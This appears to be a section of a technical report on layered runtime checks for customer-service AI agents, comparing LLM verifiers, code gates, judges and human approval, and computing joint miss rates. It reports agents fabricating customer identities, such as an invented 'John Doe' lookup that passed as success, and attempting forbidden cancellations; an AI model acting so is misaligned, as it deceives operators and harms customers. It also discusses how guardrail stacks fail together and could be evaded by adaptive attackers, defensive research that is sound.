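The highest safe success rate in any configuration was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with the general verifier. Sah and colleagues emphasize the contrast with the verifier's interception of up to 94% of non-compliant actions. But safe success was already near zero when nothing blocked the agent. Dantas and colleagues list the study as evidence that enforcement reduces the safe success rate, but in every row of the table the rate was the same or slightly higher with the verifier. They rate the certainty of their claim as very low because it rests on a single study.

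### Invented identifiers

Most of the retail violations involved made-up data, which Sah and colleagues found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one conversation, a customer changing a delivery address was reluctant to share personal details and asked for another way to verify. The model then looked up a "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, which nobody had given it. Sah and colleagues report that the tool accepted this identity and the run counted as a success.

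Dantas and colleagues explain such inventions as a reaction to enforcement, with the agent fabricating credentials after the check blocks the legitimate route. That can't be the whole explanation, because the John Doe conversation comes from the baseline, where no verifier had blocked anything.

The verifier was also unlikely to stop these lookups. Its prompt required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, since the agent needs those tools to verify anyone. The 94% interception rate was measured for GPT-OSS-20B on the same retail tasks, so it probably leaves out most of the invented identities. Sah and colleagues recommend gates that trace identifiers to their source, which could catch these identities, but did not test any.

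### How often the agents recovered

Sah and colleagues define recovery as success in a run with at least one intervention. They report rates from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks to near zero in retail, but the near-zero retail figure for GPT-OSS-20B is based on three cases, none of which succeeded.

Comparing blocked runs with unblocked ones is more informative. Among all runs with a verifier, 21.3% succeeded when there were no errors or rejections from the verifier or tools, and 18.7% succeeded when the verifier rejected something but the tools returned no errors. These agents failed most tasks whether or not the verifier intervened, so a low recovery rate is weak evidence about the effect of blocking. Only 7.7% of runs with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded, though harder tasks may cause more of both.

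In one successful recovery, a passenger claimed to have booked a basic economy ticket ten hours earlier and demanded a refund. The database showed an older booking without insurance. GPT-OSS-20B tried to cancel it anyway, but the policy verifier rejected the action. The agent then explained the rule, did not make an exception when the passenger insisted, and transferred her to a human.

Sah and colleagues present this as a safe outcome, but their results list no safe successes for GPT-OSS-20B with the policy verifier on airline tasks. Either the example comes from outside the counted runs, or their audit script found a violation in a conversation they consider compliant, in which case the safe success rates may be too low.

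The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. The versions with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the baseline and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Some of the increase comes from the planner, so adding only a verifier should take less computation.

### An experiment in which gates raised success

Reddy and colleagues replaced the language-model verifier with four short pieces of code. Before a tool changes the airline's database, these gates can block:

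- a cancellation that does not qualify
- a baggage change that charges the wrong price or removes bags against the policy
- any change to the number of passengers
- a change to a record the agent has not yet read

When a gate blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent. Reddy and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench five times each with gpt-4o-mini, with and without gates. The success rate rose from 29.6% without gates to 42.0% with them, a gain with a 95% interval of 4 to 21 percentage points. When they repeated the comparison with 15 new random seeds per task, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Gates also made the agent more consistent, increasing the share of tasks it solved on all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

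Success rose most on the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked at least one call, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. In one task, the passenger gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Across gpt-4o-mini and the larger gpt-4.1, the gated agents handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without gates did so at most once in 16. In another task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed every time.

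With gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they did not replicate it and the 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The model still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs.

They also compared each blocked call with the task's reference solution. A block was correct if the reference solution did not make that change.

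| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate is as deterministic as the others, but it was almost always wrong. It repeatedly stopped the agent from making a change the task required.

Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate, but their evidence for this is mixed. When they removed one of the five gates at a time, success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate, and then by two points. Removing any other gate raised success by three to six points. An airline might therefore do best with the cancellation gate alone, but Reddy and colleagues did not make that configuration their main test.

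### Why the results point in different directions

The two experiments differ most in what they count. Reddy and colleagues judged success only by the final state of the database, and none of their gates verifies identity. If an agent invented an identity and then made the right change, Reddy and colleagues would count a success, while Sah and colleagues would count an unsafe success. The safe success rate of the gated agents is therefore unknown.

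The policy verifier changed ordinary success, the measure the experiments share, by between −3.4 and +0.6 points, while the gates raised it by about 12 points. The gates probably helped more because their checks were better. The cancellation gate reads the booking from the database and applies an exact rule. The verifier was the same small model that had just proposed the action, so it could easily misunderstand a rule both times.

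Whether blocking helps also depends on whether the tools already reject forbidden calls. The airline's tools accept them, so blocking one prevents a wrong change. The retail tools in τ²-bench already reject many forbidden calls and leave the database unchanged. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be due to chance, but they trace most of it to a bug that blocked corrected calls the tools would have accepted. Sah and colleagues' retail tools may also have rejected many forbidden calls, but this wouldn't explain why their verifier failed to raise success on airline tasks too.

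An agent can pass a benchmark task after a block even if it never recovers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that refusal is the correct response in many τ²-bench tasks. If the task is to refuse a cancellation, blocking it leaves the database in the right state, and the agent can then give up and still pass. Some of the gain from gates probably came from such blocks, which are still useful to an airline that wants to prevent wrong cancellations.

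The original τ-bench has an extreme version of this problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) confirmed the flaw for five of the 115 retail tasks. An agent that does nothing also breaks no rules, so it would have had a far higher safe success rate on the airline tasks than any agent Sah and colleagues tested. On the retail tasks, GLM-4-9B succeeded about 5% of the time, which is no better than an agent that does nothing.

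Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set of airline tasks, so their success rates are hard to compare with those of Sah and colleagues. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that the average share of tasks that models solved on all five attempts was 40.0% on a corrected subset of the original airline tasks, up from 20.8%.

The experiments show that a precise gate in front of a permissive tool can improve task results, and that blocking some violations can still leave many others in the same conversation. They don't show that blocking makes agents less safe. Nor do they show that code beats a language-model verifier in general, because neither experiment tried both on the same model and tasks. The low recovery rates of two small models are weak evidence about current ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 completed more tasks correctly with Agent-C, which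 makes the model rewrite a forbidden call. On OSGuard, however, the Gemini judge's blocks barely changed how many tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed safely.

### Asking a person

An airline could send every blocked action to an employee, but people who review many requests tend to approve them. According to Anthropic's newer figures, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93%, and developers can face dozens or hundreds a day. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

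The company's experiment with paid testers provides stronger evidence. Each tester received one clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The judge's block rate did not change with session length.

Many users avoid permission requests. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request showed the user a command but not its effect on the files.

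Letting users write their own rules may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote permission policies blocked less overreach than those in a condition based on human approval. The difference was 25 percentage points in an early sample of 94 people, only 16 of whom had written policies. When a permission prompt showed an action that went beyond the task, the policy writers approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the other group. The rates cover different mixes of actions because the policy writers were asked only about actions their own rules had left open.

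A check can catch most errors and still stop few of them if reviewers approve what it catches. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong cancellations and sends them to employees, who reject 14% of them, about the same share as Anthropic's testers. The check and the employees together would stop about 13% of wrong cancellations, while a check that blocked them without review would stop 90%. The employees would mainly help by releasing good cancellations that the check had held by mistake.

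Fewer and more informative requests should help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, perhaps because they think harder about a whole plan or because plans need changing more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 21 agent products, point to RTBAS, a research system that asks only about risky actions. In controlled tests, it prevented all targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%, but none of the 21 products had adopted this approach.

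### When nobody answers

An agent may run overnight, when no one is there to respond. Claude Code has a mode without a user interface for such work, and in that mode it ends the run if the agent reaches the limit on blocked actions. This prevents the blocked action but leaves the rest of the task unfinished. If the software instead went ahead after a waiting period, an unanswered request would only delay the action.

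Suppose the airline's check has held 100 cancellations, 20 of them wrong, and no employee responds. Blocking them all by default prevents the 20 wrong cancellations but also the 80 right ones. Allowing them all lets all 100 go through, including the 20 wrong ones. The default therefore matters as much as the decision to escalate, and the airline should choose it separately for each kind of action.

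Waiting for an employee can also cause a gate to block a valid request. A passenger who asks to cancel 23 hours after booking qualifies under the 24-hour rule, but if an employee responds three hours later, a gate that checks the current time will block the cancellation. The software should record when she asked and apply the rule as of that time.

Benchmarks rarely measure these drawbacks. In the refund example from Sah and colleagues, the agent got full marks for transferring the passenger to a human, although the test included no human to take over. An airline that measures its own agent should count a transferred task as completed only once an employee has resolved it. A test's reported miss rate also depends on whether it counts escalations as caught errors.

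## Combining layers and measuring whether they fail together

Every check described so far lets some errors through, so developers usually combine several. When each of two checks can block an action on its own, a wrong cancellation gets through only if both miss it. Suppose one check misses 20% of wrong cancellations and another misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the second check misses 10% of whatever the first one missed, so together they miss 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. A third independent check with a 10% miss rate would bring this down to 0.2%. (A cascade doesn't have this benefit, because its second check examines only what the first one flags.)

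Some designs assume that their layers fail independently. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes the miss rate of its layered system for catching hallucinations in business software as the "product of independent layers' misses". *The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the same product for a series of detectors, but states the condition that the detectors are only weakly dependent on each other. If the checks tend to miss the same cases, the true miss rate can be several times higher than the product.

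### The joint miss rate of two checks

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two checks that examine the same cases, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This formula is exact and follows from the definition of correlation. The joint miss rate minus p₁p₂ is the covariance of the misses, and the square root is the product of their standard deviations. For the two checks above, the square root is 0.12.

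| Correlation | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.4% |
| 0.4 | 6.8% |
| 0.67 | 10.0% |

A modest correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the number of cases that both checks miss. The correlation can't exceed 0.67 here, because the weaker check misses more cases than the stronger one, and those extra misses can't overlap with the stronger check's misses. At 0.67, the weaker check catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

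False alarms accumulate, because any check can raise one. If two checks flag shares f₁ and f₂ of good actions independently, together they flag

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

Ten independent checks that each flag 1% of good actions would together flag 9.6% of them. If all ten flagged the same actions, the total would stay at 1%. Checks that overlap therefore raise fewer false alarms than independent ones, but they also miss more bad actions.

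### Fixed rules and judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks on agent actions miss the same cases. One check was the set of 174 fixed rules in AgentTrust, a guardrail Yang developed, and each rule searches an action's text for a pattern. The others were four LLM judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). The miss rates cover only the 560 of 1,119 labelled actions that should be blocked.

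| Pair | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) | −0.02 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) | 0.43 |

Claude Opus alone missed 59 cases. Adding the rules caught 52 of them, while adding Claude Haiku caught only 30, even though Haiku alone was more accurate than the rules.

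Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers. If n independent checks each miss a share g of the bad cases, together they miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the observed joint miss rate and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the checks' own miss rates, or √(p₁p₂) for two checks. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and

n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = (−2.96) / (−2.25) ≈ 1.3

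For the rules and Claude Opus, g is 0.119 and n is about 2.1. Across all pairs, two judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. Each pair of a DeepSeek model and another judge counted as 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

The lowest possible value of n is 1 only if both checks have the same miss rate. If one check misses 5% of cases and the other misses 50%, including every case the first one misses, n is 1.6 even though the second check catches nothing extra. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value next to each result. It is 1.00 for the two judges and 1.06 for the rules and Claude Opus.

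A check's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. Yang extended the rules with a set for cloud services, which lowered their miss rate by about a fifth. But every group of three judges also caught all the cases that the extended rules caught for the first time, so the extension would have added nothing to such a group.

### How far these results go

The rules had an advantage on most of the test, whose actions come from three collections, all from Yang's own project. The developers had tuned the rules on the first collection and added rules whenever a case in the second exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of the bad actions in both. They missed 52.9% in the third, which covers cloud accounts, databases and similar systems that the default rules were not written for. Even a check fully independent of the judge would, with that miss rate, let through more than half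 of the bad actions the judge missed.

The close match between 1.3% and 1.4% is also weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the two checks were weak on different collections. Most of the rules' misses (46 of 75) are in the third collection, where the correlations Yang reports imply that Claude Opus missed only one case. Applying the multiplication rule to each collection separately predicts about four joint misses in total instead of eight. The seven observed could exceed four by chance, but the gap suggests some overlap in what the rules and the judge miss among actions of the same kind.

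Yang does not claim to have proven that the rules and the judges make errors independently. None of the four rules-and-judge pairs passed a statistical test of independence with limits Yang had set in advance, and three had too few cases to pass even if their errors were perfectly independent. On 558 risky pieces of code from another research team, the rules missed 431. On this code, the rules-and-judge pairs were only about midway between complete overlap and independence, although pairs of judges overlapped more.

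None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks. Someone who knows the rules could look for an action that no rule matches, so a count near 2 does not show that the stack would withstand a deliberate attack.

The results also depend on whether escalations to a human count as catches. GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 bad actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if these count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. As a fourth judge, it added 21 catches under the first definition and 13 under the second. Yang lists five conclusions as reversing with this choice, though some changed more in size than in direction. The second definition is more realistic for an airline whose employees approve most of the requests they review.

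### Why checks miss the same cases

Checks can fail together without sharing any parts. Suppose two checks catch every wrong cancellation in the easy half of cases, and each independently misses 20% of the hard half. Each check misses 10% overall. Together they miss 4% of the hard half, which is 2% of all cases and twice the 1% that the multiplication rule predicts. Yang cites Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 result that such differences in difficulty are enough to make separately developed programs fail together.

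Case difficulty explains some of the overlap between judges, but it is hard to say how much. Yang estimated each case's difficulty from the errors of the checks outside the pair of judges. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which checks were included and how escalations were counted. Similar training could explain the rest, but the data cannot establish this.

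Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap on a task close to a groundedness check. Nine models from seven developers judged entailment between pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effectively independent votes, where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation:

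k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

As k grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ̄, or about 2.6, so adding more judges of this kind would never bring it to three. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. On 51 items, all nine judges were wrong.

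These items are harder than most refund questions an airline gets. Kohli drew a third of them from the items on which 100 human annotators disagreed most, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. A majority vote also differs from a stack in which any check can block, because it can overrule the one judge that flagged a problem.

Kohli attributes only about 7% of the shortfall to difficulty, far less than Yang's estimates. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a case that is hard for language models may be easy for people.

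Checks that work in different ways seem to overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's classifiers on recorded attacks. The probe, which reads the main model's activations, and a separate classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with the better classifier's also helped more than averaging the two classifiers' scores. The probe had learned from the same kind of data as the classifiers, so the difference probably comes from its use of activations.

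This is good evidence for combining a probe with a classifier, but it doesn't give their joint miss rate, because the comparison covers how the detectors ranked all exchanges, including those both would have caught. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to test it, which probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they are.

### Do hallucination detectors fail together?

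No published study seems to measure how often layered detectors miss the same hallucinations in an agent's own work. In the closest study, *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong numbers in financial reports. Four GPT-4o mini agents worked on each report in sequence. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer edited the result. Each agent after the first received only the previous one's text. Singh and Pawar inserted the wrong numbers after the first stage.

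At every stage, GPT-4o judged whether the text's claims were plausible without seeing the filings, and a program compared the text's numbers with the correct ones. Each prediction below is the product of these two detectors' miss rates.

| Text written by | GPT-4o misses | Number check misses | Both miss, predicted | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 28.0% | 8.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
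| Analyst | 39.6% | 26.9% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Writer | 46.8% | 35.0% | 16.4% | 23.7% |
| Reviewer | 49.1% | 32.9% | 16.2% | 23.7% |

The two detectors failed independently on the researcher's text, but their misses were correlated on later agents' text, with a correlation of about 0.32 at the last stage. This is probably because later agents replace the original number with a growth rate or a general statement. That removes the evidence both detectors need, so the same errors become hard for both to catch.

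The errors were planted, and the number check had the correct figures, which a check on a real agent would not have. The results are therefore better evidence of how overlap arises than of how many errors a real pair of detectors would miss.

Repeating the same detector helped very little. In another experiment, Singh and Pawar ran a similar number check each time one agent passed its text to the next. The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. If the checks had failed independently, they would together have missed 10.6% of the errors, but they missed 23.1%, only slightly less than the 24.6% the first check missed alone.

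That experiment also suggests that checks should run early. When a check ran after every agent, 16.2% of the errors survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% when it ran only at the end. However, the check at the end could not correct the errors it found, so part of this difference comes from the experiment's design.

Other studies combined detectors without reporting how often all of them missed the same hallucination. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), no combination of language models beat the best single one on any measure, which the paper attributes to correlated errors. *PARALLAX* (2026) combined four detectors that read hidden states. The combination scored 0.03 lower than the best single detector on TruthfulQA and 0.06 lower on RAGTruth, but 0.04 higher on HaluBench, where the individual detectors were already very accurate.

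Those four detectors all use the same kind of signal. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that detectors using a model's internal signals mostly agreed with each other, as did black-box detectors, but that the two groups had little in common. Some of the agreement within the first group is trivial, because most of those detectors also tracked how far into the answer a word appeared. The study covers models that describe images, so the pattern may differ for an airline's text.

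An airline can calculate the joint miss rate from a simpler number. *DECK* (2026) measures how well two detectors complement each other by the share D of hallucinations on which their verdicts disagree. Each disagreement is a miss by exactly one detector, so D = p₁ + p₂ − 2 × P_joint, which gives

P_joint = (p₁ + p₂ − D) / 2

If two detectors miss 20% and 30% of hallucinations and disagree on 40%, they both miss 5%. Independent detectors would both miss 6%.

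### Testing the parts and testing the whole stack

A joint miss rate for two checks still does not show how a complete stack behaves. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied seven safeguards against attempts to get harmful answers from two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b. They distinguish three quantities:

| Quantity | What the test compares | What it shows |
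|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Each safeguard faces prompts written specifically to get past it | Whether the same harmful requests can get past each safeguard |
| Joint failure | All safeguards receive the same prompt | The joint miss rate in the two-check formula |
| Failure of the assembled stack | The complete system runs from start to finish | What the operator actually faces |

Two safeguards can each fail on prompts that the other would have caught, so their individual failure rates don't determine how often both fail on the same prompt. Neither measure determines how often the combined system fails, because one safeguard may change the text that the next one reads.

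For shared vulnerability, the correlations between most pairs of safeguards on Vicuna were between 0.49 and 0.65. Two separate runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a similar correlation, 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Accounting for these differences in difficulty removed 71% of the association on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2. A high correlation between two safeguards is therefore weak evidence that they share a flaw, unless the test includes a comparison with no safeguard.

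When all seven safeguards received the same prompts on Vicuna, four almost never changed the outcome. Those four agreed because they rarely intervened, so their correlation can't be used to judge whether their methods are similar. In every comparison with enough data, the combined stack let through more attacks than predicted from the separate tests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar problem with false refusals. They ran 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to the harmful ones, through each safeguard and the full stack on Vicuna.

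| Estimate or measurement | Share of harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Vicuna without safeguards | 0.08 |
| Safeguard with the most refusals | 0.39 |
| Prompts that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone | 0.60 |
| Prediction if the safeguards refused independently | 0.81 |
| Assembled stack | 0.83 |

Based on the separate tests, the assembled stack should have refused 60 prompts, but it refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the prompt instead of only allowing or blocking it. One adds instructions, and the other has the model answer several altered copies. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, these changes together produce refusals that neither produces alone.

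The figures are much higher than an airline should expect, because the prompts resemble harmful ones and the models are old. The result also doesn't apply equally to every stack. If all the checks read the same input and only return "allow" or "block", the stack flags exactly the cases that at least one check flags, apart from random variation in the verdicts. An operator needs a separate test of the whole stack mainly when a check rewrites text, adds instructions or makes the agent try again.

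Yang's data include an example with checks that only return verdicts. On 246 harmless actions, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, six of them on the same actions. Together they flagged 28 actions, or 11.4%, while independent checks with the same false-alarm rates would have flagged about 33. The rules shared at most one false alarm with any of the other four judges.

### A worked stack for the airline's agent

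The table below assigns each kind of check to one of the airline agent's enforcement points. All the error rates in this example are assumptions chosen to show the calculation. The miss rate applies only to the errors in the third column, and the false alarm rate is the share of good conversations that the check interrupts.

| Enforcement point | Check | Errors it should catch | Assumed miss rate | Assumed false alarm rate |
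|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Probe, then a guard model | Requests that break the content policy | 20% | 0.1% |
| Retrieved text | Fixed rule that admits only current, approved pages | Outdated or planted text | 5% | 0.5% |
| Tool call | Schema and origin checks | Malformed or invented arguments | 10% | 1% |
| Tool call | Deterministic gate | Cancellations that do not qualify | 2% | 0.2% |
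| Tool call | LLM judge | Cancellations the passenger has not agreed to | 20% | 1% |
| Tool result | Fixed rule on who owns the record | Other passengers' data | 1% | 0.1% |
| Answer | Groundedness check | False refund rules | 15% | 5% |
| Answer | Comparison with the tool log | Claims about actions that never happened | 10% | 1% |

The airline should count layers separately for each kind of error, because not all eight checks work against every error. For example, comparing the agent's report with the tool log won't catch a cancellation the passenger didn't want if the agent reports the cancellation accurately.

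Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 wrong cancellations. In 600 of them the booking does not qualify, and in 400 it qualifies but the passenger has not agreed. The gate checks only whether the booking qualifies, so it misses all 400 cases where the passenger has not agreed. The judge has no access to tool results, so assume it misses 90% of the cases where the booking does not qualify. Also assume that the two checks' errors are independent within each group.

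| | Does not qualify (600) | Passenger has not agreed (400) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | 12 | 400 | 412 |
| Judge alone | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| Gate and judge | 11 | 80 | 91 |

Multiplying the overall miss rates of 41.2% and 62% predicts 255 joint misses. The actual number is 91, because each check is strong where the other is weak. This corresponds to a correlation of about −0.69 in the formula.

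Most of the remaining misses are cases that only the judge can catch. A second judge that also misses 20% of them would reduce the 80 to 16 if its errors were independent of the first judge's. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.43, as those of Claude Haiku and Claude Opus do, about 44 would remain. The airline could instead require the passenger to press a button labelled "Cancel my booking", which code can check. If passengers pressed it by mistake in 5% of these cases, independently of the judge's errors, four would remain.

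For false refund rules, the main risk is that several checks depend on the same source. Suppose the agent states 1,000 false rules, and 50 of them come from an outdated help page that the rule on retrieved text let through. The groundedness check accepts all 50 because they match the page. It also misses 15% of the other 950, so it accepts about 193 false rules in total.

The airline could add a solver-based check that misses 25% of those 950 errors. Both checks use a language model to interpret the agent's answer, so this example assumes a correlation of 0.3 between their misses. About 80 of the 950 errors would then get past both checks. If the airline had translated the solver's rules from the same outdated page, the other 50 errors would also get past both, for a total of about 130. Correcting the page would remove those 50 misses, compared with the 63 that adding the solver removes.

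If the eight checks in the table raise false alarms independently, they interrupt 8.6% of good conversations. If the false alarms overlap more or less than that, the share still stays between 5%, the groundedness check's own rate, and 8.9%, the sum of all eight rates, unless the checks change each other's input. Reducing the groundedness check's rate to 1% would lower the total to 4.8%, while removing the gate would lower it by only about 0.2 percentage points. The airline could therefore start by running the groundedness check only on answers that state a fare or refund rule.

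To replace these assumptions with measurements, the airline should run every check on the same labelled cases and record every verdict, even after one check has blocked a case. Otherwise it can't tell which errors the later checks would also have caught. It should also record which model produced each verdict. In Yang's tests, an older model than the one requested answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to Claude Opus, often with no other sign of the change. The airline should then run the assembled stack on complete tasks and measure the safe success rate.

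Joint misses are rare in a good stack, so measuring them takes many bad cases. If n independent bad cases produce no joint miss, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. In Yang's first collection, none of the 129 bad actions got past both the rules and a judge, but the joint miss rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the airline would need about 3,000 bad cases without a joint miss.
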